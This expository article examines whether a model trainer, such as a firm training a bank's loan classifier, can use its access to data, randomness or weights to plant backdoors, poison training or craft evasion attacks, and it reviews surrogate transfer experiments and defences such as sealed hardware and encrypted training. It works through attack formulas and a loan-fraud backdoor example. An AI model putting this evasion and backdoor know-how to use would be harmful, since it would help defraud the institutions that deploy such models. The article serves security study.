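# Can a model trainer use its access to training-time inputs to attack the trained model?

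## The model trainer, its access and the attacks in question

Organisations that use machine learning often have someone else train their models. For example, a bank may want a program to decide loan applications but lack the computers and staff to build it. The bank sends an outside firm years of records, which list each applicant's age, income, address and requested amount, and whether the loan turned out well. The firm sends back a finished model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use a similar case in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* to ask how much power the firm keeps after delivery.

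Before accepting the model, the bank can run it on records it held back and count the mistakes, which would soon expose a poor model. But Goldwasser and colleagues point out that spot checks on typical records miss errors on rare inputs. A dishonest firm could build a model that does well on the bank's test but approves any application with the right small change, say in the last digits of the requested amount. The firm could then sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that makes the change for them.

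A trainer is any party that runs all or part of the procedure that turns data into a model. Examples are the bank's contractor, a central server that coordinates joint training by several companies, and each of those companies. Trainers see and control things that outsiders do not, and the question is how much each of those things helps a trainer that later wants the model to make particular mistakes.

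### What the firm runs and what it can keep

The bank's model is a classifier, a function that takes an input and picks one answer from a fixed set, here "approve" or "refuse". *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early study of malicious training, describes classifiers that are neural networks. The network multiplies and adds to turn the input into a probability for each possible answer, then picks the most probable one. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are its parameters, or weights. A loan model can work with few parameters, while commercial AI assistants have billions or even trillions, according to *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024).

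Training sets the parameters. The firm's program starts with random values, takes a small batch of records, and compares the model's answers with the labels, which are the right answers in the data. A loss function $\ell(y, x, w)$ turns the gap between the label $y$ and the model's answer on input $x$ into a number, low when the model does well. The program then works out how a slight change in each parameter would change the loss, nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers it, and goes on to the next batch. After many rounds the parameters $w$ come close to solving

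$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(y_i, x_i, w),$$

where $n$ is the number of records.

This loop uses randomness to set the starting values, to order the records, and sometimes to add noise that protects the privacy of the people in the data. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for auditing outsourced training, the customer publishes everything an auditor needs to replay a run: the starting model, the data, the order of the batches, the update rule, the randomness and the numerical settings. Even then, two honest runs on different hardware can produce slightly different numbers.

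By the end, the firm may hold:

- the inputs and their labels (any example the trainer can see during training is a training-time input);
- the training code and its settings;
- the random numbers, which the firm drew and could have chosen;
- intermediate models, meaning copies of the weights from earlier points in the run;
- the final weights;
- access to the model once the bank is using it, if only as a customer who files an application and sees the answer.

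The bank cannot tell from the delivered file which of these the firm kept.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

If the requested amount rises while an applicant's other details stay fixed, the model's answer changes at some amount from "approve" to "refuse". That amount marks a point on the model's decision boundary, the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one answer to another. Applications lie at different distances from the boundary, and an attacker who wants a different answer has to change an application enough to cross it.

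An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the model err. Goodfellow (2018) notes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that the field has no agreed definition. He coined the term for images with changes too small to see, but later came to prefer a wider sense that covers any input "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The narrower sense fits the bank's case better, because a loan application has to stay plausible and the applicant still wants roughly the same loan. From here on, the alteration is small unless otherwise stated.

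An attacker can make the bank's model give a wrong answer in three ways. Evasion means feeding adversarial examples to a trained model. Poisoning means changing the training data, or the updates that go into the model, so that the model makes the errors the attacker wants. A backdoor is a hidden property, planted during training, that lets anyone with a secret backdoor key control the output. Goldwasser and colleagues define it as a pair of procedures. The first trains a classifier and generates the key. The second takes the key and any input, and returns a nearby input that gets the opposite answer.

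The attacks differ in whether the attacker changes the model and in when the harm occurs. Evasion does not change the model, and the harm occurs when someone submits an altered application. Poisoning changes the model, and the harm can begin with the first ordinary customer. If the firm flipped the labels on one district's records, for example, the model may refuse honest applicants from that district without any further action by the firm. A backdoor also changes the model, but the model behaves normally until someone with the key submits an altered input. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require the attacker to control data both during training and after deployment.

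These categories partly overlap. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning, and NIST classifies many backdoors as poisoning attacks. An altered application that triggers a backdoor may also look just like one used in an evasion attack, but the weakness it exploits has a different origin. Gu and colleagues compare ordinary adversarial examples to bugs in a model trained without malice, whereas someone creates a backdoor deliberately. They also expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were eliminated, because neural networks are supposed to treat inputs with certain features differently.

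### Watching and interfering

A trainer can exploit its position in two ways. A passive trainer runs the agreed procedure faithfully and only afterwards uses what it saw or kept. An active trainer changes the data, the procedure, the random numbers or the weights to gain an advantage later. Evidence on whether seeing the inputs helps a passive trainer does not settle whether controlling the training helps an active one, or vice versa.

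Security researchers usually call a passive party "honest-but-curious", meaning that it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data it handles. *Silenzio* (Sander and Eisenbarth, 2025) assumes a cloud provider of this kind and aims to protect the customer's privacy. A passive trainer that wants to attack the model gathers information in the same way but uses it for the attack.

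Descriptions of the active trainer differ mainly in how much it can change. Gu and colleagues let it add its own records, alter the settings or write the final weights by hand, as long as the model fits the customer's design and passes the customer's accuracy test. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, assume a trainer that fully controls the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a trainer that runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. This trainer still counts as active, though an inspector who checked only its data and algorithm would find nothing wrong. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, worry about a trainer with a motive other than sabotage, a company that promises regulators it will add privacy noise during training but secretly leaves it out because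 the noise makes the model worse.

Some arrangements separate access to the inputs from control of the training. In the bank's case the firm has both, so the distinction can seem to make no practical difference.

Suppose the firm gathers and cleans the bank's records but trains the model inside a trusted execution environment, which is an isolated part of a machine. Even someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read or alter the code and data inside, and an outsider can check which program is running there. If the whole training loop runs in this environment and the weights leave only after being encrypted with the bank's key, the firm sees every input but never the weights.

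Such hardware exists but is awkward to train in. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says it could in principle be used throughout a model's life, but warns that using it for training requires larger changes to infrastructure and makes models harder to debug. Ge and colleagues report that only the newest platforms, such as Nvidia's B200, fully support it on both the main processor and the graphics chips (GPUs) that do most of the computation in training. In their tests on language models, training inside the sealed part of an ordinary processor took 8 to 9.2 times as long as standard GPU training. That slowdown would probably be acceptable for a small loan model. Their own faster design runs the heavy calculation on unprotected GPUs, which need the current weights to do it, so the company can read the weights again. The protection is also incomplete.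 *TENNOR* (2026), a system for training inside such hardware, hides the pattern of memory accesses, which can reveal the inputs, but does not protect against attacks through timing, power use or physical tampering.

Suppose instead that the bank encrypts its records before sending them. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, which is enough to train a simple model. *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the client sends encrypted data and encrypted noise, the server runs the training, and the client gets back an encrypted model. The server sees neither the inputs nor the weights, and it does not draw the random noise. On two datasets, one of them made up of credit-card defaults, accuracy was at most 1.82% lower than with unencrypted training.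 But training was slow, and a single step on the credit data took 343 seconds on 50 processor threads at 128-bit security. The proofs also cover only smooth, convex problems, which excludes most neural networks.

This kind of encryption stops a passive trainer but may not stop an active one. Sander and Eisenbarth, whose scheme also trains on encrypted data, state that it has no way to detect a provider that departs from the protocol. An active trainer also does not always need to see the inputs, since one of the backdoor constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues works on any given classifier without access to the training data.

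In mixed cases, the trainer sees only part of the training process. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) describes CalTrain, a system built on early sealed hardware. The first layers of the network run inside that hardware and the rest run outside, so the operator sees the labels and the later layers, but neither the raw inputs nor the first layers. In *Client-Cooperative Split Learning* (2026), several trainers each hold one segment of the network. Each can read its own weights and the signals from the segment before it, but not the inputs or the true labels.

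| Arrangement | Inputs | Labels | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outsourcing | visible | visible | visible |
| All training in sealed hardware, on records the firm prepared | visible | visible | hidden |
| First layers sealed, later layers outside | hidden | visible | later layers only |
| Training on encrypted data | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| Split learning, one trainer's view | hidden | hidden | own segment only |

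### What an evasion attacker needs to know

The value of each kind of access depends on what the attack requires. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) divides an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features (which facts about an applicant the model takes in), the learning algorithm, and the parameters learned in training. An attacker may have any combination of these. An attacker with all four is the strongest, and tests against it show the most harm that evasion can do.

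The four do not count equally. For evasion, Demontis and colleagues have the attacker solve

$$\max_{x'} \; \ell(y, x', w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is the honest application, $x'$ the altered one, and $\varepsilon$ the largest change the attacker allows itself. This is training turned around. Training holds the inputs fixed and moves the weights to lower the loss; evasion holds the weights fixed and moves the input to raise it. The formula contains $w$, and the training data appear nowhere in it. Whoever has the weights can compute directly which small change to an application does the most damage, and that is already the strongest ordinary evasion attack.

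So a firm that kept the final weights gains little for evasion by also keeping the bank's records. The records may help when the search gets stuck. Demontis and colleagues restart it from an example of the opposite class, and an old record would work, but so would any similar record from elsewhere.

The terms for these levels of access don't have fixed meanings. An attacker with white-box access sees all the model's parameters, while one with black-box access sees only its answers to queries. NIST's definition of a white-box attacker also includes knowledge of the training data, and NIST would call an attacker with the parameters but not the data "gray-box". Goodfellow complains that authors use "black box" for very different amounts of access. The same terms can also describe the access of someone who inspects a model for tampering, so it matters whose access is meant.

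The trainer's advantage over other attackers also depends on how the bank releases the model. Liu and Sharma set out what each form of release discloses. If the bank only answers queries, outsiders can only run the model. If it publishes the weights, outsiders get the parameters and the architecture, and any attacker can then mount the same white-box evasion attack as the firm. Even then, only the firm would have seen the training data and controlled the training procedure.

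An attacker without the weights must train a surrogate model to imitate the target, build adversarial examples on the surrogate, and hope that they also fool the target. If the attacker has only its own data to train on, Goodfellow says, the result depends partly on luck. A passive trainer has an advantage here because it has seen the records used to train the bank's model, whereas an outsider must collect similar ones. Seeing the inputs therefore matters most when the trainer does not keep the final weights, whether because sealed hardware blocked access to them, the firm deleted them as agreed, or the bank later retrained the model itself.

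## Training samples near the decision boundary

A firm that no longer has the model's weights may still know the bank's training records. Some of those records probably lie close to the decision boundary, and a trainer that knew which ones might have a list of easy targets. How useful that list is depends on whether training leaves many records near the boundary and whether the attacker can choose its targets.

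### Measuring the distance

The boundary distance of an input $x$ is the size of the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer:

$$d(x) = \min_{\delta} \; \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x+\delta) \neq F(x),$$

where $F$ is the classifier. A near-boundary sample is an input for which $d(x)$ is small. The double bars stand for some measure of size, and the answer depends on which one. Researchers mostly use the $L_2$ measure, which is ordinary straight-line length, or the $L_\infty$ measure, which is the largest change to any single entry.

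For a linear classifier there is an exact formula. Such a classifier computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ and answers according to its sign, and the $L_2$ distance is

$$d(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

Suppose the bank's model uses only two inputs, the amount requested ($x_1$) and the applicant's existing debts ($x_2$), both in units of \$10,000. It refuses when $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 10$ is positive, so $w = (3,4)$, $b = -10$ and $\lVert w \rVert = 5$. An applicant who asks for \$20,000 and owes \$20,000 is at $(2,2)$, with a score of $6 + 8 - 10 = 4$ and a distance of $4/5 = 0.8$ from the boundary. The shortest route to the boundary lowers the request to \$15,200 and the debts to \$13,600, and anything slightly below that gets approved. A second applicant, at $(4,3)$, has a score of 14 and a distance of 2.8. To reach the boundary by the shortest route, this applicant would have to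 lower the request from \$40,000 to \$23,200 and the reported debts from \$30,000 to \$7,600.

Whether the attack works also depends on which entries the attacker can change. If the bank checks debts independently, the attacker can change only the requested amount. The first applicant can then get approved by asking for a little under \$6,700, but the second cannot get approved for any amount because the debts alone keep the score positive.

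In a linear model, an input's distance from the decision boundary determines the model's confidence, and vice versa. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, and Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* that this probability rises steadily with distance from the boundary. The model would assign refusal a probability of about 98% at $(2,2)$ and more than 99.9999% at $(4,3)$. They expect roughly the same relation in neural networks, which behave almost linearly close to the data.

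A neural network's decision boundary is curved and lies in thousands of dimensions. No formula gives an input's distance to it, so researchers find the distance by searching. If they have the weights, they can follow the gradient of the loss until the model's answer changes, then repeatedly halve the last step to find the crossing point. The HopSkipJump attack needs only the model's answers. It starts from an input on the far side of the boundary and moves along the boundary towards the original input. A method that takes less computation adds random noise to the input and counts how often the answer changes.

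A search of this kind can only overestimate the distance, because it may miss a shorter route. Xu (2023), in *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance*, ran three versions of HopSkipJump on 200 images and compared each result with the shortest distance that any version found. The usual version came within 10% of the shortest distance for only 107 images. A version that tried a starting point from every other class, dropping unpromising ones along the way, did so for 199.

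All these methods need the weights, the model's answers or a surrogate model, because boundary distance depends on both the input and the model. A firm that prepared the bank's records but trained inside sealed hardware cannot tell from the records alone which ones ended up near the boundary. If it had kept the weights, it could measure the boundary distance of any input, including ones it made up. In the example, anyone who knows $w$ and $b$ can write an application for \$20,000 with debts of \$10,100, which lies 0.008 from the boundary.

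### Whether the same inputs are easy for every model

The records would be more useful to a trainer who lacks the weights if the same inputs lay near the boundary of every model for a task, because the trainer could then find those inputs with another model. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (Raina and Gales, 2023) uses an input's distance from the boundary to measure how easy it is to attack, which it calls "sample attackability". An input is attackable for a given model if this distance is below a strict threshold, and robust if it is above a second, larger threshold. An input is universally attackable if it is attackable for every model in a set.

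They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of 60,000 small colour images each, with 10 and 100 classes. They measured distances on three networks of different designs and trained a small detector to predict which images were attackable. They then applied the detector to new images and a fourth network that was not used to train it. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of flagged images that were flagged correctly with the share of images that should be flagged and were, and which equals 1 for a perfect detector. For universally attackable images in CIFAR-100, the detector scored 0.831. A simpler method, which averaged the confidence of the three known networks and flagged the least certain images, scored only slightly lower, at 0.827. The detector outperformed the confidence method by much more on universally robust images, scoring 0.565 against 0.074.

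The networks seemed to agree on many of the easy images. When Raina and Gales looked for CIFAR-10 images attackable on the fourth network but on none of the other three, two of their three methods scored only 0.006. Flagging every image would have scored higher if such images made up more than about 0.3% of the test set, so they must have been very rare. A trainer with a good substitute for the bank's model could therefore probably guess many of the easy inputs, at least for images.

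For images, the choice of attack also makes little difference. Their order from easiest to hardest to attack under a simple one-step method closely matched their order under five other methods, with rank correlations above 0.8 (1 would mean identical order).

For text, however, Raina and Gales found rank correlations below 0.2 between two attacks that replace words in film reviews and tweets (*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, 2023). They attribute this to the attacks' different rules about permitted changes. One attack draws its replacements from lists of similar words and the other from a language model, so a review that is easy to alter under one set of rules may be hard to alter under the other. On the film reviews, each of four attacks alone fooled four language models on 61% to 85% of the reviews that the models had classified correctly, while at least one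 attack succeeded on 96% to 98%.

Loan applications are probably more like text than images in how an attacker can alter them. An attacker can change a pixel slightly without anyone noticing, but can change only certain entries in an application, depending on what the bank checks. A list of near-boundary records made for one kind of alteration may be of little use for another.

### Choosing the easiest inputs

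*Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) measures how many queries an attacker saves if it can rank inputs by difficulty. The attacker has black-box access and sees the probability that the model gives each class. It has a pool of images that the model classifies correctly, and it wants to fool the model on as many of them as possible, no matter which ones, with the fewest queries.

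One test used a CIFAR-10 network that its makers had trained to resist adversarial examples. The attack, called AutoZOOM, estimates from queries which way to alter an image, and continues until the image fools the model or the attack has used 4,000 queries. The attacker first queries each of 1,000 images once and computes

$$\max\left(0,\; \log p_y - \max_{i \neq y} \log p_i\right),$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and the other term belongs to the strongest rival. This gap is zero at the boundary. In the loan example it equals the size of the score, 4 for the first applicant and 14 for the second. The attacker then works through the images from the smallest gap to the largest. Suya and colleagues compared this order with a random one, and with a perfect order that they could only work out after attacking every image. The table shows the average number of queries over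 five runs.

| Images fooled, out of 1,000 | Perfect order | Ranked by the gap | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 34 | 1,070 | 25,005 |
| 20 (2%) | 119 | 1,170 | 51,325 |
| 50 (5%) | 581 | 1,765 | 130,284 |
| 100 (10%) | 2,002 | 3,502 | 261,883 |

Ranking cut the number of queries needed to attack the first ten images by 96%. About 1,000 of the 1,070 queries probably went to the ranking itself, at one query per image, which leaves about 70 for the attacks. A trainer with the weights could rank the images locally, without querying the bank's model.

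Comparing ranking with a random order somewhat overstates the benefit of ranking, because the random-order attacker could spend up to 4,000 queries on a hopeless image before moving on, although the easiest 100 images took only about 20 queries each. An attacker that picked images at random but gave up on each after 50 queries would probably have succeeded on ten images with roughly 5,000 queries. Ranking would still need fewer queries, but by a factor of about five instead of 23.

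The same ranking did less for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories. The pool held 100 images, and the attacker had to make an ordinary network give each one the answer it considered least likely. Fooling the network on one image took 32,490 queries with ranking and 22,178 in random order. Ranking did help with larger numbers of images, reducing the queries needed for five from 199,595 to 89,541. Suya and colleagues suspect that ImageNet networks fit natural photographs so closely that the gap on an unaltered photograph is a poor guide to how hard it is to attack. When they used surrogate models to alter the images before ranking them, the first success took 28 queries, compared with 15,046 in random order.

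The absolute numbers are now mainly of historical interest because more efficient attacks appeared after the experiments began, several of which Suya and colleagues list. Their comparison still shows that some inputs are far easier to attack than others, and that an easily computed measure can often identify the easier ones. But the method works on any pool of suitable images, whether or not the model was trained on them.

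### Why training samples tend to lie farther away

Training samples may even be a worse place than new samples to look for inputs near the decision boundary. The evidence comes from membership inference, a privacy attack that tries to determine whether a particular sample was in a model's training set. Several of these attacks guess that a sample was in the training set if it is far from the boundary, meaning that it takes a large change to the sample to alter the model's answer.

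Let $m$ be the score of a training record, counted as positive when the model gives the right answer. Logistic regression uses the loss $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, which keeps falling as $m$ grows but never reaches zero, so a higher score always lowers the record's loss. The loss pushes the score up with strength $1/(1+e^{m})$, which is 0.5 for a record on the boundary, 0.018 for a score of 4, and less than a millionth for a score of 14. Training therefore pushes hardest on records nearest to the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

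A straight boundary cannot move away from one training sample without shifting for all the others, but a large network has enough parameters to bend its boundary around individual samples. Training does not directly move the boundary away from new samples, so they end up farther from it only to the extent that they resemble the training data. Training tends to move the boundary away from the training samples, but does not always do so, because it can also lower the loss by scaling up all of $w$ and $b$, which makes the model more confident without moving the boundary.

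This also limits what a passive trainer can learn by watching. If the firm listed the records near the boundary halfway through the run, the list would probably be partly out of date by delivery, because the rest of the training would affect those records most.

Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, used HopSkipJump to measure how far images lie from the decision boundary. They trained six networks on each of four image datasets, varying the amount of training data. Networks trained on less data overfit more, meaning that they do much better on their training samples than on new ones. In the most overfitted CIFAR-10 network, the average $L_2$ distance was 1.0755 for training images, almost ten times the 0.1102 for unseen ones.

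They also calculated a radius within which the network's answer provably (up to sampling error) stays the same, which gives a lower limit on the distance to the decision boundary. In the same network, the average radius was 0.1814 for training images and 0.0909 for unseen ones. The gap generally grew with overfitting, but it varied considerably. In another CIFAR-10 network the averages were almost equal, at 0.1036 and 0.1032, and in one face-recognition network the unseen images had the larger radius.

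Xu argues that studies of this kind overstate how much farther training samples lie from the decision boundary than unseen samples. They usually give a misclassified sample a distance of zero, because it needs no change to produce an error. An overfitted network misclassifies many unseen samples and few training samples, so this convention lowers the average for unseen samples even if the correctly classified ones lie just as far away. Xu repeated the comparison with only correctly classified samples. For a CIFAR-10 network trained on 50,000 images, the chance that a random training image lay farther from the boundary than a random unseen one fell from 69.8% to 62.9%.

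In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2020) found hardly any difference between training and unseen images in their distance to the decision boundary. They used white-box access to follow the gradient to the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 network with 94% accuracy on new images, the average distance of correctly classified images was 51.3 for training images and 50.3 for unseen ones, with a standard deviation of about 15 in both groups. For a CIFAR-100 network of the same type, the averages were 52.6 for training images and 53.3 for unseen ones. These distances are not comparable with Li and Zhang's, which use a different scale. Guessing membership from distance was about as accurate as guessing at random.

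Overfitting explains part of the disagreement. Xu's network was 18 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on new ones, while Rezaei and Liu's CIFAR-10 network was only about 6 points more accurate. But Rezaei and Liu also found no useful gap in distance in a badly overfitted CIFAR-100 network, where the difference in accuracy was almost 49 points. Xu did find a useful gap in less overfitted CIFAR-100 networks. The method of measurement probably matters too, since Rezaei and Liu warn that their distances are approximate and that a more accurate method might reveal more. Training samples probably do lie somewhat farther from the boundary on average, clearly farther in overfitted networks and only slightly farther in networks that generalise well.

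Even if training samples are far from the decision boundary on average, many may still lie near it, and an attacker would care about those. In *Understanding Data Importance in Machine Learning Attacks*, Wen, Backes and Zhang (2024) measured the distance to the boundary for every training image in three datasets and compared it with the image's importance, an estimate of how much the image contributes to a model's accuracy. In large groups, less important images lay closer to the boundary, but this relation disappeared for individual images, and two images of similar importance could lie at very different distances.

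A trainer who saw the data but not the weights could estimate importance as Wen and colleagues did, using a simple nearest-neighbour method in place of the network. It would get a pool of records in which near-boundary samples are somewhat more common than usual, but it still could not tell which ones they were.

### Attackers with a free choice and attackers with one input

Whether a list of near-boundary samples helps an attacker depends on what the attacker wants. Some attackers accept any misclassified input. A fraud ring that invents applicants, for example, benefits from any application the bank wrongly approves. Other attackers need one particular input misclassified, as when a real applicant wants their own application for a particular loan approved. This distinction is separate from the usual one between "targeted" and "untargeted" attacks, which is about whether the attacker needs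 a particular wrong answer.

An attacker who can choose any input gains a lot by picking easy ones, as the queries in the CIFAR-10 test show. But the training set is not an especially good place to find them. Rezaei and Liu's CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 0.6% of its training images and 6.1% of unseen ones, all unaltered. An attacker who knows the right answers and wants only a mistake would therefore find one about ten times as often among new images.

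The bank's records could still be valuable to the fraud ring because loan records, unlike photographs, are private and hard to collect. An outsider may have no realistic applications to start from, while the firm has thousands. This advantage comes from the scarcity of the data, so it would be just as large even if none of the records lay near the boundary, as long as the ring could alter them into something useful.

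The list is almost useless to an attacker with one fixed input. An applicant at $(4,3)$ is 2.8 from the boundary no matter how many other people are 0.8 from it. In the CIFAR-10 test, AutoZOOM without surrogate models fooled the hardened network on 64.3% of the images within 4,000 queries each. An attacker with one randomly chosen image from that test would have failed more than a third of the time, even though the ten easiest images together took only 34 queries. If the input comes from the training set, for instance because the applicant is a returning customer, the attack will if anything be slightly harder.

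Old records can help a fixed-input attacker by providing a starting point for HopSkipJump, which has to begin on the far side of the boundary. Xu's comparison shows that the choice of starting point can determine whether the search finds a short route. A refused applicant could start from the record of someone the bank approved. But Xu took the starting points from a separate set of images and needed only one correctly classified image per class. So one approved application from any source might be enough, and an attacker who got one from a borrower wouldn't need the training set.

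Choosing a different starting point does not move the boundary. The applicant at $(4,3)$ can be approved with a change smaller than 2.8 only if someone changes $w$ or $b$, which a passive trainer by definition does not do.

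## What knowledge of the training data adds to an evasion attack

A passive trainer that kept the records but not the weights has to attack the bank's model through a surrogate. An outsider can also attack through a surrogate, trained on other records, so the trainer's advantage depends on how much better its surrogate is than the outsider's.

### How an attack carries over from a surrogate

The firm trains the surrogate on the remembered records and labels, then uses the surrogate's loss gradient to find a small change that makes the surrogate approve a refused application. The firm does this on its own computers, so the bank has nothing to notice until the firm submits the altered application.

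The attack works if the two models react to changes in similar ways, and Demontis and colleagues derive a measure of how similar they are. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, which points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and let $\hat g$ be the surrogate's gradient at the same input. If the attacker may change the input by at most $\varepsilon$ in the $L_2$ measure, its best move against the surrogate is a step of length $\varepsilon$ along $\hat g$. Over a short step the target's loss is roughly linear, so it rises by about

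$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon \, \lVert g \rVert \cos\theta, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\lVert \hat g \rVert \, \lVert g \rVert}.$$

An attacker with the target's weights would step along $g$ itself and raise the loss by $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert$. The cosine, which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment, is therefore the fraction of this white-box effect that the surrogate attack achieves. At 1 the surrogate works as well as the target's own weights, at 0 the attack leaves the loss unchanged, and below 0 it lowers the loss.

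The two-input loan model gives a small example. The bank refuses when $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 10$ is positive, and the applicant at $(2,2)$ is 0.8 from the boundary. Suppose the firm's surrogate has the rule $4x_1 + 3x_2 - 10$. In a linear model the gradient always lies along the weights, so the cosine is

$$\frac{4 \cdot 3 + 3 \cdot 4}{5 \cdot 5} = 0.96.$$

The applicant is also 0.8 from the surrogate's boundary. A step of that length takes the application to $(1.36, 1.52)$, where the bank's score is still 0.16, so the bank refuses. The firm needs a step of at least $0.8/0.96 \approx 0.83$ to reach the bank's boundary. With a step of 0.85, the applicant asks for \$13,200 and reports debts of \$14,900, and both models approve.

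If the surrogate ignored debts, the cosine would be 0.6 and the attacker would need a step of 1.33. If the surrogate's weights were $(4,-3)$, the cosine would be 0 and no step along that direction would get the application approved.

The failed step of 0.8 shows why attackers go well past the surrogate's boundary. Demontis and colleagues use the whole allowance $\varepsilon$ because an example that fools the surrogate by a wide margin is more likely to fool the target too.

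They tested the measure on several kinds of classifier trained to tell handwritten eights from nines. The better a surrogate's gradients matched the target's, the closer its attacks came to doing as much damage as a white-box attack. They found the same pattern in detectors of malicious Android apps.

They also found that some surrogates are unreliable because their loss changes a lot when the attacker retrains them on another sample from the same source. An attack on such a surrogate may exploit a weakness found only in that copy. Simpler models, trained to avoid fitting the data too closely, had a loss that varied less and usually made better surrogates for evasion.

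### Experiments that vary the attacker's data

Measuring how much the victim's training data helps an attacker requires comparing surrogate models that differ only in whether they share training data with the target. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) came closest to this in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*. They objected that earlier work usually gave the attacker and victim identical data, which is unrealistic when companies guard their data.

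Richards and colleagues split each of four image datasets so that surrogate and target shared 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their training images for the classes they had in common. Each model trained on half of the original data, so the size of the training set stayed the same. Surrogate and target also had the same architecture. Richards and colleagues measured success as the drop in the target's accuracy, averaged over five runs, and calculated how closely this drop followed the share of common data.

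| Dataset | Correlation between shared data and success |
|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 |

Attackers who had more of the victim's training data did clearly better on two datasets and slightly better on a third. On CIFAR-10, having more of it tended to hurt, and some attackers with none of the victim's images did better than attackers with all of them. Richards and colleagues had no explanation for the CIFAR-10 results.

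Part of the reason may be that CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, so two separate samples of a class probably differ more. The CIFAR-100 models also went through the training data 200 times, compared with 20 for the CIFAR-10 models, which gave them more opportunity to fit individual images. Both differences would make it more useful to know exactly which images the victim used.

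These correlations measure how consistently success rose with shared data, so a high correlation is possible even when the gain in success is small. The alterations were also large, since each pixel could change by up to 0.3, nearly a third of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do.

In an earlier experiment, knowledge of the training data seems at first to matter much more. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, use a framework called FAIL to describe an attacker by knowledge of the features, the algorithm and the instances (the training examples), and by leverage, meaning which features the attacker can change. To test knowledge of instances, they attacked a network that reads handwritten digits, with 100 attempts at each level of knowledge.

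| What the attacker had | Attempts that fooled its own model | Attempts that fooled the target |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 80% | 80% |
| 70% of the training set (35,000 images) | 93% | 18% |
| 80% of the training set plus fresh images, 45,000 in all | 90% | 18% |
| 80% of the training set plus fresh images, 50,000 in all | 96% | 19% |

The fall in success from 80% to 18% could come entirely from losing the weights. Suciu and colleagues suggest that success declines sharply when the attacker has fewer of the victim's training examples, but their attacker in the first row also had the weights, and they did not test a surrogate trained separately on the full training set. Among the attackers without the weights, having up to 15,000 more images changed the outcome of one attempt in 100.

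Other gaps in the attacker's knowledge mattered at least as much. When the attacker could not see a frame three pixels wide around each image, only 3% of attempts fooled the target. The loan firm would not have this problem, because it knows which facts about an applicant the model receives as input, and would still know them if it deleted every record.

Attackers who cannot get the victim's data often collect their own from another source. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, using pictures from Bing and Google. They gathered 10,000 pictures from each search engine for each of three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. They then trained 72 models that differed in dataset source, model architecture and the balance between the two classes (the three differences DUMB stands for), and ran about 13,000 tests.

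Architecture made the clearest difference. Attacks worked better when the surrogate and target had the same architecture, even if their training pictures came from different search engines, and mostly failed when the architectures differed.

The evidence on the source of the data is weaker. Alecci and colleagues used surrogates trained on pictures from Bing to attack targets trained on pictures from Google, then did the reverse, and found different success rates. So the source can matter, but this comparison does not show how much an attacker would gain by training a surrogate on the victim's own pictures.

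The ratio between the classes mattered too. In the men-or-women task, when one class made up only 20% of the training pictures, an attacker could easily pass off a picture from that class as one from the larger class, but the reverse was very hard. If most of the bank's past loans turned out well, bad applications are the rare class, so a fraudster trying to pass off a bad application as a good one probably has the easier task. The firm knows this ratio from the records, but an outsider might also find it in the bank's annual report.

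### The most recent measurements

In the largest recent experiment, the value of the training data depended heavily on the method of attack. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 networks to detect faces faked or manipulated by computer, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (earlier training on a different, general task) and five sets of training images. For each network, the researchers altered 2,000 fake images to make it classify them as genuine, then tested the altered images on the other 59 networks. No pixel changed by more than 8/255 of its range.

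The two attacks were AutoAttack, which runs several standard methods, and CW-EOT, which searches for a change that still works after the image has been slightly rotated, shifted, resized and blurred with noise. With the weights, AutoAttack succeeded 99.8% of the time and CW-EOT nearly 100%. Without them, the average transfer rate (the share of images that also fooled another network) was 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT.

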